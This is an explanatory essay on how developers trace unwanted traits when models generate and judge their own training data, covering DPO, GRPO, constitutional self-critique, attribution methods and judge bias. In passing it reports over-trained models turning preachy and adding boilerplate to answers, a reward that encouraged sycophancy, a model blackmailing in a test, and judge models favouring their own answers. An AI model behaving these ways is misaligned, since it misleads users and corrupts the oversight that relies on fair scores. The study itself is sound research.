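# Tracing the causes of behaviour when AI models generate and judge their own training data

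## How a model comes to train on its own output, and what tracing a behaviour requires

The language models behind chat assistants get their behaviour in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. In post-training, its developers use example answers, comparisons between answers, and scores to push it towards the answers they want. At first people supplied nearly all of this material. For example, a contractor would read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Models now do much of that work. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at 1 to 10 dollars or more and that of a model's label at under one cent, and describes AI feedback as the eventual default. Models also write many of the prompts and answers, and the model that writes or grades is often the one being trained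 or its immediate predecessor.

This arrangement makes it harder for developers to find what caused an unwanted trait in a model. A trait is a measurable tendency, such as flattering the user or overusing a word. Data attribution is the branch of machine learning that estimates how much a given piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. Most of its methods assume that someone collected the dataset before training began and that it stayed the same until the end.

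With a dataset like that, the work is laborious but clear. Suppose a model overuses a word. An investigator searches the stored examples for the word, checks where those examples came from, removes them, trains a second model on the rest and counts how often it uses the word. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes a training pipeline that produces this kind of dataset. Developers sample two responses to each prompt from a starting model, people mark the better one, and the model trains on a static file of the results. The paper adds that, in practice, one would like to reuse a public preference dataset and skip the sampling and labelling, in which case the investigator can download the data.

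### One round of the loop

A self-training loop replaces the static file with a cycle. In each round, the current model generates outputs, a judge scores or compares them, and an update on the results produces the next model. The model being trained is usually called the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over responses: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

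In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A separate, unchanging model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts after being given eight samples. The fine-tuned model, or policy, answered each prompt four times. These rollouts (responses sampled from the policy during training) differed because sampling involves chance. The policy then judged its own responses, using a grading prompt with five criteria to score each one out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one in a preference pair and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, unless their scores tied. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced the next model, which wrote and graded the responses that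 formed 6,942 pairs for the following round.

Even in this small, well-documented loop, a search of the training pairs would miss some influences. The grading examples are based on human rankings, but an earlier fine-tuned version of the model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human order. To decide when to stop training, they had Claude 2, a model from a different company, compare the outputs of successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on 253 validation prompts. Claude 2 wrote none of the training pairs, but its preferences helped determine which checkpoint became the next policy and therefore wrote the next round's data.

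### From a preference to a change in the model

The update in that experiment was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

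Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response ("winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("loser"). The pairs come from $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually a copy of the policy from before the update. The loss penalises the policy for departing from the reference, and $\beta$, often 0.1, sets the strength of that penalty. The quantity $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

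The gradient of the loss, the direction in which parameters would have to move to increase it most steeply, shows what one pair does. For a single pair it is

$$-\beta\, w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Training steps in the opposite direction, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight $w$ is large when the policy, measured against the reference, still favours the rejected response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference and $w$ is 0.5. Once the chosen response has gained 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 5, with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about 0.27. The same pair with the same label therefore moves the model by a different amount depending on when it arrives in training, and an investigator who has only the pair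 cannot tell how much it changed the model.

A response's label does not determine whether training makes it more or less probable. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. As intended, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less, while unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this partly to overlap in meaning between responses, which causes training on one pair to affect the probabilities of responses in another.

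Offline, iterative and online DPO differ in the source $\mathcal{D}$. In offline DPO, it is a fixed file. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates a batch, trains on it, and then generates a new one; Yuan and colleagues did this twice. Online DPO shortens the cycle to a single training step. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, and has a judge model choose between them. The judge sees the pair in both orders and its scores are averaged, because judges tend to favour one position. The policy then takes one gradient step on the resulting pair, or in practice on a batch of 128, and the updated policy generates the responses to the next prompt.

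Researchers use the terms "online" and "iterative" loosely. Kim and colleagues call a procedure online DPO even though it trains on a whole dataset before generating another, and some surveys treat the two terms as synonyms. The important details for tracing are how often the data change and whether the reference model changes with them. Guo and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reset it to the current policy at the start of each iteration and whenever the two drift too far apart. Because the weight $w$ depends on both the policy and the reference model, reconstructing the effect of a pair requires a copy of each.

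Developers accept training data that keeps changing because they get better models. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Guo and colleagues found that the offline model's win rate against its starting point fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model kept improving. Human raters compared the best version of each and preferred the online model's summary 63.74% of the time and the offline model's 7.69% of the time. The rest were ties.

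Reinforcement learning offers another route from scores to an update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model for mathematics, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes for each an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

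If one of four rollouts is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.73. If three are correct, each of those has an advantage of about 0.58, and if all four are correct, every advantage is zero. An identical response with an identical reward can thus have a large effect on the model or none, depending on what else the policy sampled. Removing one rollout from the group also changes the advantages of the rest. Other parts of the update matter too. *OR Else* (2026) recounts how work on a variant called Dr. GRPO identified a bias in the original objective that can favour longer responses. A trait like wordiness may therefore come from how the update is calculated rather than from any example in the data.

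### Four recipes

The loop takes several established forms. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced constitutional self-critique, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles. In a later stage, a model also uses such principles to compare answers. The broader family is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that a model does. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared RLAIF with training on human labels, and raters liked the two resulting models equally well on summarisation and helpful dialogue.

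| Recipe | Who writes the prompts | Who writes the responses | Who judges | Does the judge change? | How long the data serve in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional self-critique (Bai and colleagues) | People (42,496 prompts meant to provoke harm) and a pretrained model (140,335) | A helpful assistant model writes and revises; a model fine-tuned on the revisions writes the pairs and rollouts | A separate feedback model labels the harmlessness pairs; a preference model scores the rollouts | No, once the preference model exists | Revisions and pairs for a training stage, rollouts for the update they feed |
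| RLAIF (Lee and colleagues) | Existing datasets of posts and dialogues | Existing datasets supply the pairs; the policy writes the rollouts | An off-the-shelf model labels the pairs; a reward model scores the rollouts | No, in the standard version | Pairs while the reward model trains, rollouts for the update they feed |
| Self-rewarding training (Yuan and colleagues) | A fixed outside model | The current policy, four per prompt | The current policy | Yes, every round | One round |
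| Online DPO (Guo and colleagues) | Existing preference datasets | The current policy, two per prompt | A separate, larger model | No | One training step |

The entries in the judge column can vary, because each recipe has variants. In standard RLAIF, the judge model's labels are used to train a reward model, which then stays fixed while the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale" and suggest either retraining it periodically on responses from the latest policy or dropping it and having the judge model score each rollout directly from 1 to 10. In one of their experiments, the judge was the same checkpoint as the initial policy.

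That overlap persists in current work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 both as the policy and as the stand-in for a reward model, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 supplying expert feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a variant called meta-rewarding, which also trains the model's judging ability by having it grade its own grades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the extreme case in theory, a loop whose reward is $\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the current policy gives to its own response, so there is no separate judgement to inspect.

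### Tracing as a counterfactual question

Tracing a behaviour to a cause requires establishing what the model would do if that cause were absent. If a model overuses a word, finding the word in a thousand training responses does not establish this. The model may have used the word in those responses because it already had the habit, though training on them may have made the habit worse.

The question also needs a definite cause, and the possible causes in a loop vary widely in size. Removing a prompt removes every response to it and every label on those responses. Removing a single response leaves the prompt in place, so the investigator must decide whether to substitute the next-best sample or nothing. A label can be flipped while both texts are kept. A judge can only be replaced, either by another judge or by the same judge with other instructions. Guo and colleagues ran something close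 to that comparison when they told the judge to prefer shorter responses, and the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. The instruction explains that drop, but no single pair the judge labelled does. Each principle in a constitution similarly influences many critiques or comparisons. An investigator may also want to remove a whole round to learn whether a trait was there before it.

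For a single item in a fixed dataset, the literal way to answer is leave-one-out retraining. Train a model on the full dataset $D$, train another on $D$ without the item $z$, and compare:

$$\Delta(z) = f(\theta_{D}) - f(\theta_{D\setminus\{z\}})$$

where $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces and $f$ is any measure of the behaviour, such as the frequency of a word. The definition is hard to argue with and nearly useless at scale. Ranking the 10,906 pairs of Yuan and colleagues this way would take 10,906 extra trainings of a 70-billion-parameter model, and more than that in practice, because two trainings on the same data can differ by chance. Leave-one-out also misreads redundancy. If two examples teach the same habit and either would suffice, removing one changes nothing, and both come out innocent.

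Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a cheaper score, TracIn, which needs only the training run that actually took place. Whenever the run takes a step using example $z$, the method estimates how much that step changed the loss on a test example. The estimate comes from a first-order approximation. A step of size $\eta_j$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_j \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_j, z)$, where $\ell$ is the training loss, so a quantity $f$ falls by roughly $\eta_j$ times the dot product of its own gradient with that of the example. Summing over $J(z)$, the set of steps whose batch contained $z$, gives

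$$\operatorname{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j\in J(z)} \eta_j\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_j, z)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)$$

Let $f$ be the loss on a sample of the behaviour in question, $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)$, where $y^*$ is a response that shows the trait. A positive score then means that training on $z$ made that response more probable. Putting the DPO gradient into the formula shows what the score amounts to for a preference pair. Each step contributes

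$$\eta_j\,\beta\, w\; \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*)\cdot\left[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

with every term evaluated at $\theta_j$. The contribution is positive when the trait aligns with the chosen response more than with the rejected one, as the model's gradients measure alignment. A pair in which both responses show the trait equally may contribute next to nothing, however often the word appears in it. The contrast within the pair does the work, and a text search is blind to it.

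Computing TracIn in full requires the parameters at every training step. The practical version instead adds up dot products at a few saved checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns can reduce accuracy. The theory behind TracIn assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. The same survey notes that the earlier methods it covers define influence by changes to the training set, whereas TracIn defines it by the steps of training. TracIn therefore divides credit among examples for what happened in the actual training run, and whether the sum also predicts what would have happened without an example has to be tested empirically.

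### Two properties that break the fixed case

Leave-one-out and TracIn both assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails in a loop, because the first round's pairs help train the policy that generates the second round's responses and, under self-rewarding training, also scores them. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied attribution for online reinforcement learning and found that each record both drives an update and shapes the data that the updated policy will collect. One can compute TracIn scores that ignore the effect on later data, but the researchers warn that the errors may compound exponentially over rounds. They think retraining would take too much computation to be a practical alternative.

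An investigator also cannot simply extend the gradient calculation to cover an update's effect on later data, because sampling a response is a random draw and one cannot differentiate through it in the ordinary way. In online DPO, the parameters $\theta$ affect which responses the policy samples, and therefore which one the judge marks as chosen and the size of the loss. Guo and colleagues differentiate only the loss and treat the sampled responses and their labels as constants, so the gradients of the run don't capture how one update altered the data for the next. Hu and colleagues respond by narrowing the question to a single round, within which the data are fixed, and ask only which records moved the policy from the start of that round to its end. This leaves out every influence that takes longer than a round to act. Over a longer span, "without this example" can mean either that the later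 data stay as they were or that the altered model generates them anew.

The other property is that the data may never be stored. Training on a static dataset reads it from a file, but online DPO does not need a pair after its gradient step. The summarisation experiment of Guo and colleagues ran for about 12,000 steps with batches of 128, so it used some 1.5 million pairs, compared with fewer than 11,000 in the two rounds of Yuan and colleagues. Someone has to decide in advance to log the pairs, along with the judge's scores and the checkpoints that determine each pair's weight. Running the loop again from the same starting model will not recover lost pairs unless the random draws repeat exactly, because different draws lead to different responses, and training on those responses produces a different policy.

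## Tracing a behaviour through written principles, critiques and revisions

Constitutional self-critique gives investigators more to read than the other recipes do, because the model writes out part of the process in English. Developers can log each revised answer with the critique that came before it. If the finished model is preachy, investigators can try to trace the behaviour from an answer to a critique and from the critique to a principle, but tests support only some of these links.

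### From a harmful prompt to a training example

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and with 182,831 red-team prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. The assistant answered each prompt, usually harmfully. The researchers then drew one of 16 principles at random, each consisting of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. Under one of them, for example, the assistant looks for anything inappropriate for young children and then makes the answer more suitable for them. The assistant wrote the critique and then the revision, which became the starting point for another pass under a newly drawn principle. Four passes per prompt produced about 731,000 revisions.

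A training example from this stage contains only the original prompt and a revised answer, without the principle, the critique or the earlier answer. The text search that works on a fixed dataset would therefore find no principle in these files. The same happens with newer methods such as *Reflect* (2026), in which principles guide a model's answers while it is in use and the answers can later serve as training data. To link a revision to its principle, an auditor needs the generation log, with the principle, the critique and the previous answer for each pass. Bai and colleagues also put sample critiques and revisions in the prompt, because the assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision. The log should include these samples, since a stylistic habit in them could reach revisions under every principle, and comparing the principles with each other would not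 expose it.

The paper is inconsistent about which revisions the model trained on. Its introduction describes fine-tuning on the final revisions, but its methods section includes the revisions from every pass. The difference matters for tracing because, if the model trained only on final revisions, an early revision could influence it only by shaping later ones.

The researchers mixed the revisions with two sampled answers to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture in batches of 1,024 sequences. A single update therefore combines revisions made under many different principles with helpfulness answers generated without any principle.

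### From a comparison to a score

For the reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses, A and B, to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model received a text containing the prompt, both responses and one of 16 further principles, again drawn at random. The text ended where the answer should come. The researchers rescaled the feedback model's probabilities for A and B to add up to 1, which gave a soft label such as 0.7. An auditor can log this label together with the principle. The label shows how strongly the feedback model preferred one response to the other, but it comes with no written reason.

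In a variant, the helpful assistant wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming one of the options, after which the probability of that option was close to 1. Models trained on such confident labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers clamped the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Nearly every label then ended up at one of the two limits, so the labels no longer showed how confident the assistant was, although its written reasoning was available. According to Lambert, the modern form of feedback model explains before choosing, so an auditor of a current system is more likely to find a written argument than a usable probability.

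The researchers then trained a preference model on the 182,831 comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. A preference model gives each response a single score $r(x,y)$. In the usual form of such models, training fits $\sigma(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))$ to the label. The loss is linear in the label, so with principles drawn at random, training over many similar pairs pushes the fit towards the average label:

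$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big) \approx \frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16} p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the label that the feedback model would give under principle $c$. Suppose A is a preachy response and B is a plain one. Three of the 16 comparison principles discourage preachy, over-reactive or condescending answers. If the label for A is 0.2 under those three and 0.6 under the other 13, the average is 0.525, and the preachy response wins narrowly. The preference model would learn the same thing if each of the 16 principles led to a label of 0.525, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

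During reinforcement learning, the policy answered all the earlier prompts, plus 491,142 new red-team prompts and 474,300 new helpfulness prompts. The preference model scored the answers, but no principle was sampled for any of them, so even a complete log would link each answer only to its score.

### Following a preachy answer back

Bai and colleagues print one full chain of revisions to an answer for a user who wants to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The assistant's first response gives practical tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the fourth ends with "Always try to act in an ethical and respectful manner towards others." Suppose a trained model habitually ends its answers with moral advice like this, and an auditor has identified the fourth revision as a possible source.

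The critique just before the sermon explains why the legal warning disappeared, but not why the sermon appeared. In that critique, the assistant wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and that the answer should simply call stealing wrong and point to assistance programmes. The published chain doesn't identify the principle behind the critique, but the mention of children suggests the one about age-appropriate answers. The assistant also saw the principle's revision request, which could have produced a moral suited to nursery school children on its own.

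The sermon might also be a softened version of the plea not to commit a crime that ended the third revision. That revision followed a critique in which the assistant called for stronger discouragement and said the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although the answer already did. If the plea led to the sermon, then part of the cause is a mistaken criticism from one pass earlier. The assistant may also just tend to end on a moral. It sampled its text at random, so another sample under identical conditions could have ended differently.

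Testing these explanations takes little compute because it requires no training. The auditor can regenerate the fourth revision a few hundred times with another principle, without the critique, or with the plea deleted from the previous answer, and count how many of the new revisions moralise. The result would show where this sentence came from, but the trained model's habit could still have a different cause.

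Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made their models overly harsh, or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most red-team answers. They attributed this to over-training, in which a policy keeps raising its score after the score has stopped tracking what the designers want. If so, a slight bias towards preachy answers in the comparison labels would be enough to cause the behaviour, even if the revisions weren't preachy. The researchers tried rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction and thought the behaviour improved, though they report this as an impression, not a measurement. Testing a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning would help narrow down the cause. If that copy is already preachy, the likely cause is the revisions or something earlier, and if it isn't, the likely cause is the comparisons,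 the preference model or the length of training.

### Whether a critique causes the revision

To test whether the critiques mattered, Bai and colleagues had the assistant revise its answers without them and compared the harmlessness scores. Critiques helped the smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, though revisions with critiques always scored slightly higher. In samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the researchers found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

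The researchers kept the critiques, partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This justification is awkward, because if a large model's revision is about as harmless without the critique, something else is mostly making it harmless. But the experiment compared only average harmlessness scores. A critique could leave that average unchanged and still determine whether an answer mentions food banks or lectures the user, so someone tracing preachiness would need to compare revisions made with and without critiques again and score them for preachiness.

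Developers can also limit what influences the revision besides the critique. In the templates of *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the model writes its critique as a rationale with a short list of required changes. A second prompt includes that critique but not the principle, and tells the model to use only the critique, so the principle can't directly influence the revision. Other influences remain possible because the template also tells the model to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short, and the model may not follow the instruction to use only the critique.

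Written reasons for a label raise the same doubt. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested it on judge models that compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older extraction system, and explained their choice. The researchers kept the texts fixed and changed only the tags attached to them. The judge saw no tags, correct tags, swapped tags or a credible-looking but meaningless badge, and in one condition swapped tags followed by the correct ones. The most useful cases for tracing are those in which the judge reached the same verdict with swapped tags as with none. For these, the researchers measured how far the explanation moved:

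$$\delta = \frac{1-\cos(e_{\text{swapped}},\, e_{\text{none}})}{2}$$

where $e$ is a numerical representation of the explanation's text and $\delta$ runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1. An explanation that shifts with the tags while the texts and the verdict stay put is a poor guide to what produced the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues report substantial rationalisation of this sort over a dataset of 1,000 summaries. It fell markedly when the judge had to write down its evidence, with quoted passages, and could not edit it before scoring.

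Summaries with misleading tags are quite different from constitutional critiques, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But an auditor could use the same design by keeping two responses fixed, swapping the principle, and checking whether the label and the written reason change together.

### Changing the principles

Developers can also change the constitution itself. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on the harmlessness of the revisions. They describe many of their principles as quite similar, so the remaining principles may hide the effect of removing one, as can happen in leave-one-out retraining. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method on 300 conversations to reduce a set of 58 Anthropic principles to 15 before training. The effect of removing one principle should be easier to detect when fewer of them overlap.

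In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the constitution to a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest dialogue models trained with it became harmless assistants, although detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. An auditor could correctly trace any refusal by such a model to that principle and learn almost nothing, because the model has to work out for itself which requests are bad for humanity.

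More specific wording can have a large effect. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* tested this on a mental-health chatbot.

That 2025 paper reports a total score of 24.08 for a model with four specific principles and 18.29 for one with vague principles. When the researchers made only two of the four vaguer, the score fell to 19.45, about four fifths of the full drop. Those two principles may account for most of the difference, or the four may depend on each other. Changing two at once can't show which explanation is right. A comparison model with 3 billion parameters and no principles scored 19.92, more than the model with vague principles, so the choice of base model can matter as much as the text.

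Replications on small open models also suggest that the base model influences the result. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their safety training removed. Harm fell significantly in the Llama-based models and less in the others. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the whole workflow to Llama 3-8B, using DPO in the final stage. The success rate of attacks dropped by 40.8% and helpfulness by 9.8%. The final model also showed clear signs of collapse, which Zhang suggests may come from the poor quality of a small model's own outputs. Searching the constitution would not reveal this cause, because none of the principles call for collapse.

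The cleanest intervention comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and worked with 89 of them. A model scores each response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

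Here $s_k$ is the score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The researchers got the starting weights by fitting the sum to rankings that the same model had produced. To test a change of weights, they kept the prompts, candidate responses and training procedure fixed, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those responses. When they raised the reward for conservative argument and lowered the reward for liberal argument by the same amount, all three open models they tried shifted towards conservative answers, even on political topics absent from the training data. Only the weights differed between the runs, so changing them caused the shift.

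Visible weights also let the researchers find an unintended incentive for sycophancy in the fitted reward. Penalising sycophancy instead made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Sycophancy is often impossible to detect from a single response, since agreement may be sincere, so the grader compared each response with a fresh one to the same prompt without the user's opinion. The method is limited for a self-training loop because it uses a fixed pool of candidates, while each retrained model would write new ones.

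### Inferring principles from the choices

Sometimes the labels survive and the reasons don't, or the written principles fail to explain what the labels reward. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues developed a method for working backwards in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). Given a set of preference pairs, they look for a short constitution $c$ that lets a language model $M$ reproduce the original choices:

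$$\arg\max_{c}\ \operatorname{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

where $p_o$ are the original preferences, $p_M(c)$ are those that the model gives when prompted with the constitution, and $n$ caps the number of principles. The algorithm has five steps. A model sees individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain each choice. A clustering step groups near-duplicates, and the algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

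The researchers first tried it on data with known causes, 30 pairs built from three arbitrary rules such as preferring cats to dogs. The inferred principles often closely matched the real ones. The researchers also reversed the human labels in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, so that a model's usual judgements would mostly be wrong. They inferred a constitution from half the comparisons and tested it on the other half. A model given the constitution agreed with 61% of the reversed labels, compared with 34% for a model without one. The constitution clearly carried information about the labels, but using it required a capable model. In a smaller version of the experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions that worked for GPT-4o.

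Findeis and colleagues note that high reconstruction accuracy doesn't establish that the labeller used the inferred principles, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. On the original AlpacaEval labels, a model with no constitution did about as well as one with it, so accuracy there is weak evidence about the principles. A self-training loop is likely to resemble this case, because the labels come from a model with preferences similar to those of the model reconstructing them.

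The method is more useful for suggesting possible causes. Some of the constitutions inferred from the original labels included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which the annotators probably never consciously applied. An auditor could likewise run the method on a loop's logged comparisons and look for a preference for moralising that is missing from the official constitution. The next step would be to intervene, for example by relabelling the pairs without that preference and training again.

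In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) show that the text of a constitution only partly explains a judge model's choices. Across three datasets and six model set-ups, they compared a judge that received the whole constitution with a majority vote over the separate principles. The two agreed on 73% of response pairs. The judge was somewhat more accurate, at 64.5% against 60.7%, so it was adding its own way of weighing the principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they picked the same response about 72% of the time, while repeated runs of one model agreed 80.5% of the time. Clarifying the principles raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78% but hardly affected agreement between models.

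The researchers conclude that one should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it, and they say this also holds for constitutions used in training. If a developer replaces the judge between rounds but leaves the constitution unchanged, the cause of the labels has changed, and a log that records only the principles would not show this.

### Constitutions and rubrics in current training

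Developers still train on written principles, but they have changed or dropped most of the steps above. Lambert notes that Anthropic's methods have changed substantially since its early Claude models, although the company still uses a constitution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned the Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

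Rubrics have become popular for tasks with no single correct answer. In one recipe Lambert describes, a model writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each prompt, and developers use reinforcement learning to train the policy to meet them. Unlike a preference model's score, the score for an answer can be broken down by criterion. But because a model wrote the criteria, an auditor who traces a habit to a criterion still needs the prompt that produced that criterion to find out where it came from.

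The current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is much longer than the lists of 2022. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put it at 20,000 words on the podcast *Scaling Laws* and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes a move away from training the model on a simple list. Askell and colleagues say the document's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. That may well be true, but it is hard to check passage by passage. A log can record which of 16 short principles was used, but if a judge receives a long document whole, the log doesn't show which passage mattered. An auditor would have to delete passages and see whether the labels change.

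Some of the constitution's influence may not pass through critiques or labels. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about the constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves. Training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but didn't improve results on a held-out assessment. These are a developer's findings about its own models. If they hold, a trait could come from an essay or story that contains no example of the behaviour, and an auditor could read every critique and revision in the log without finding the source.

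## What a model acting as judge passes on through its scores

A constitutional critique gives an auditor prose to read, but in self-rewarding training and online DPO, the judge often contributes only a score or a choice between two responses. The judge's preferences still shape the policy, because they determine which responses training makes more probable. An auditor can see some of these preferences, such as a preference for long answers, in the responses that win. Other preferences have reached models through lists of numbers in which no reader would notice them.

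### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output more highly than it deserves. It is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by comparing how different judges treat the same answer. They had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The bias of model $j$ on question $q$ is

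$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

where $r_{kqj}$ is the position that judge $k$ gives to $j$'s answer, with 1 as the best. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models favoured themselves. The bias persisted when the judges had no grading criteria, and it weakened slightly when the researchers revealed who had written each answer. In simulated consultations with patients it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

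A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. A model that values cited sources, for example, will probably cite them in its own answers and reward them in other models' answers, which is enough to produce a positive bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task in which models make selections instead of writing text, so style could not influence the judge. When judges weren't told which model had made each selection, they no longer favoured their own and showed a small bias against them. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

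Some of the self-preference in earlier studies may be guesswork by judges on questions that were too hard for them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for that answer, then replaced it with another model's equally bad answer and measured again. On one dataset, a judge with 7 billion parameters was 37.6% likely to vote for its own inferior answers, only 4.9 percentage points more than for the substitutes. For a 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the figures were 22.3% and 11.9 points, so the larger judge had more self-preference left after the correction.

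About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but in their abstract they appear to apply the same figure to the results that remained significant, so the share is unclear. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the medical result, because Ansari and colleagues found a gain for all eight models. If every judge had ranked at random, gains and losses would have cancelled out across the models.

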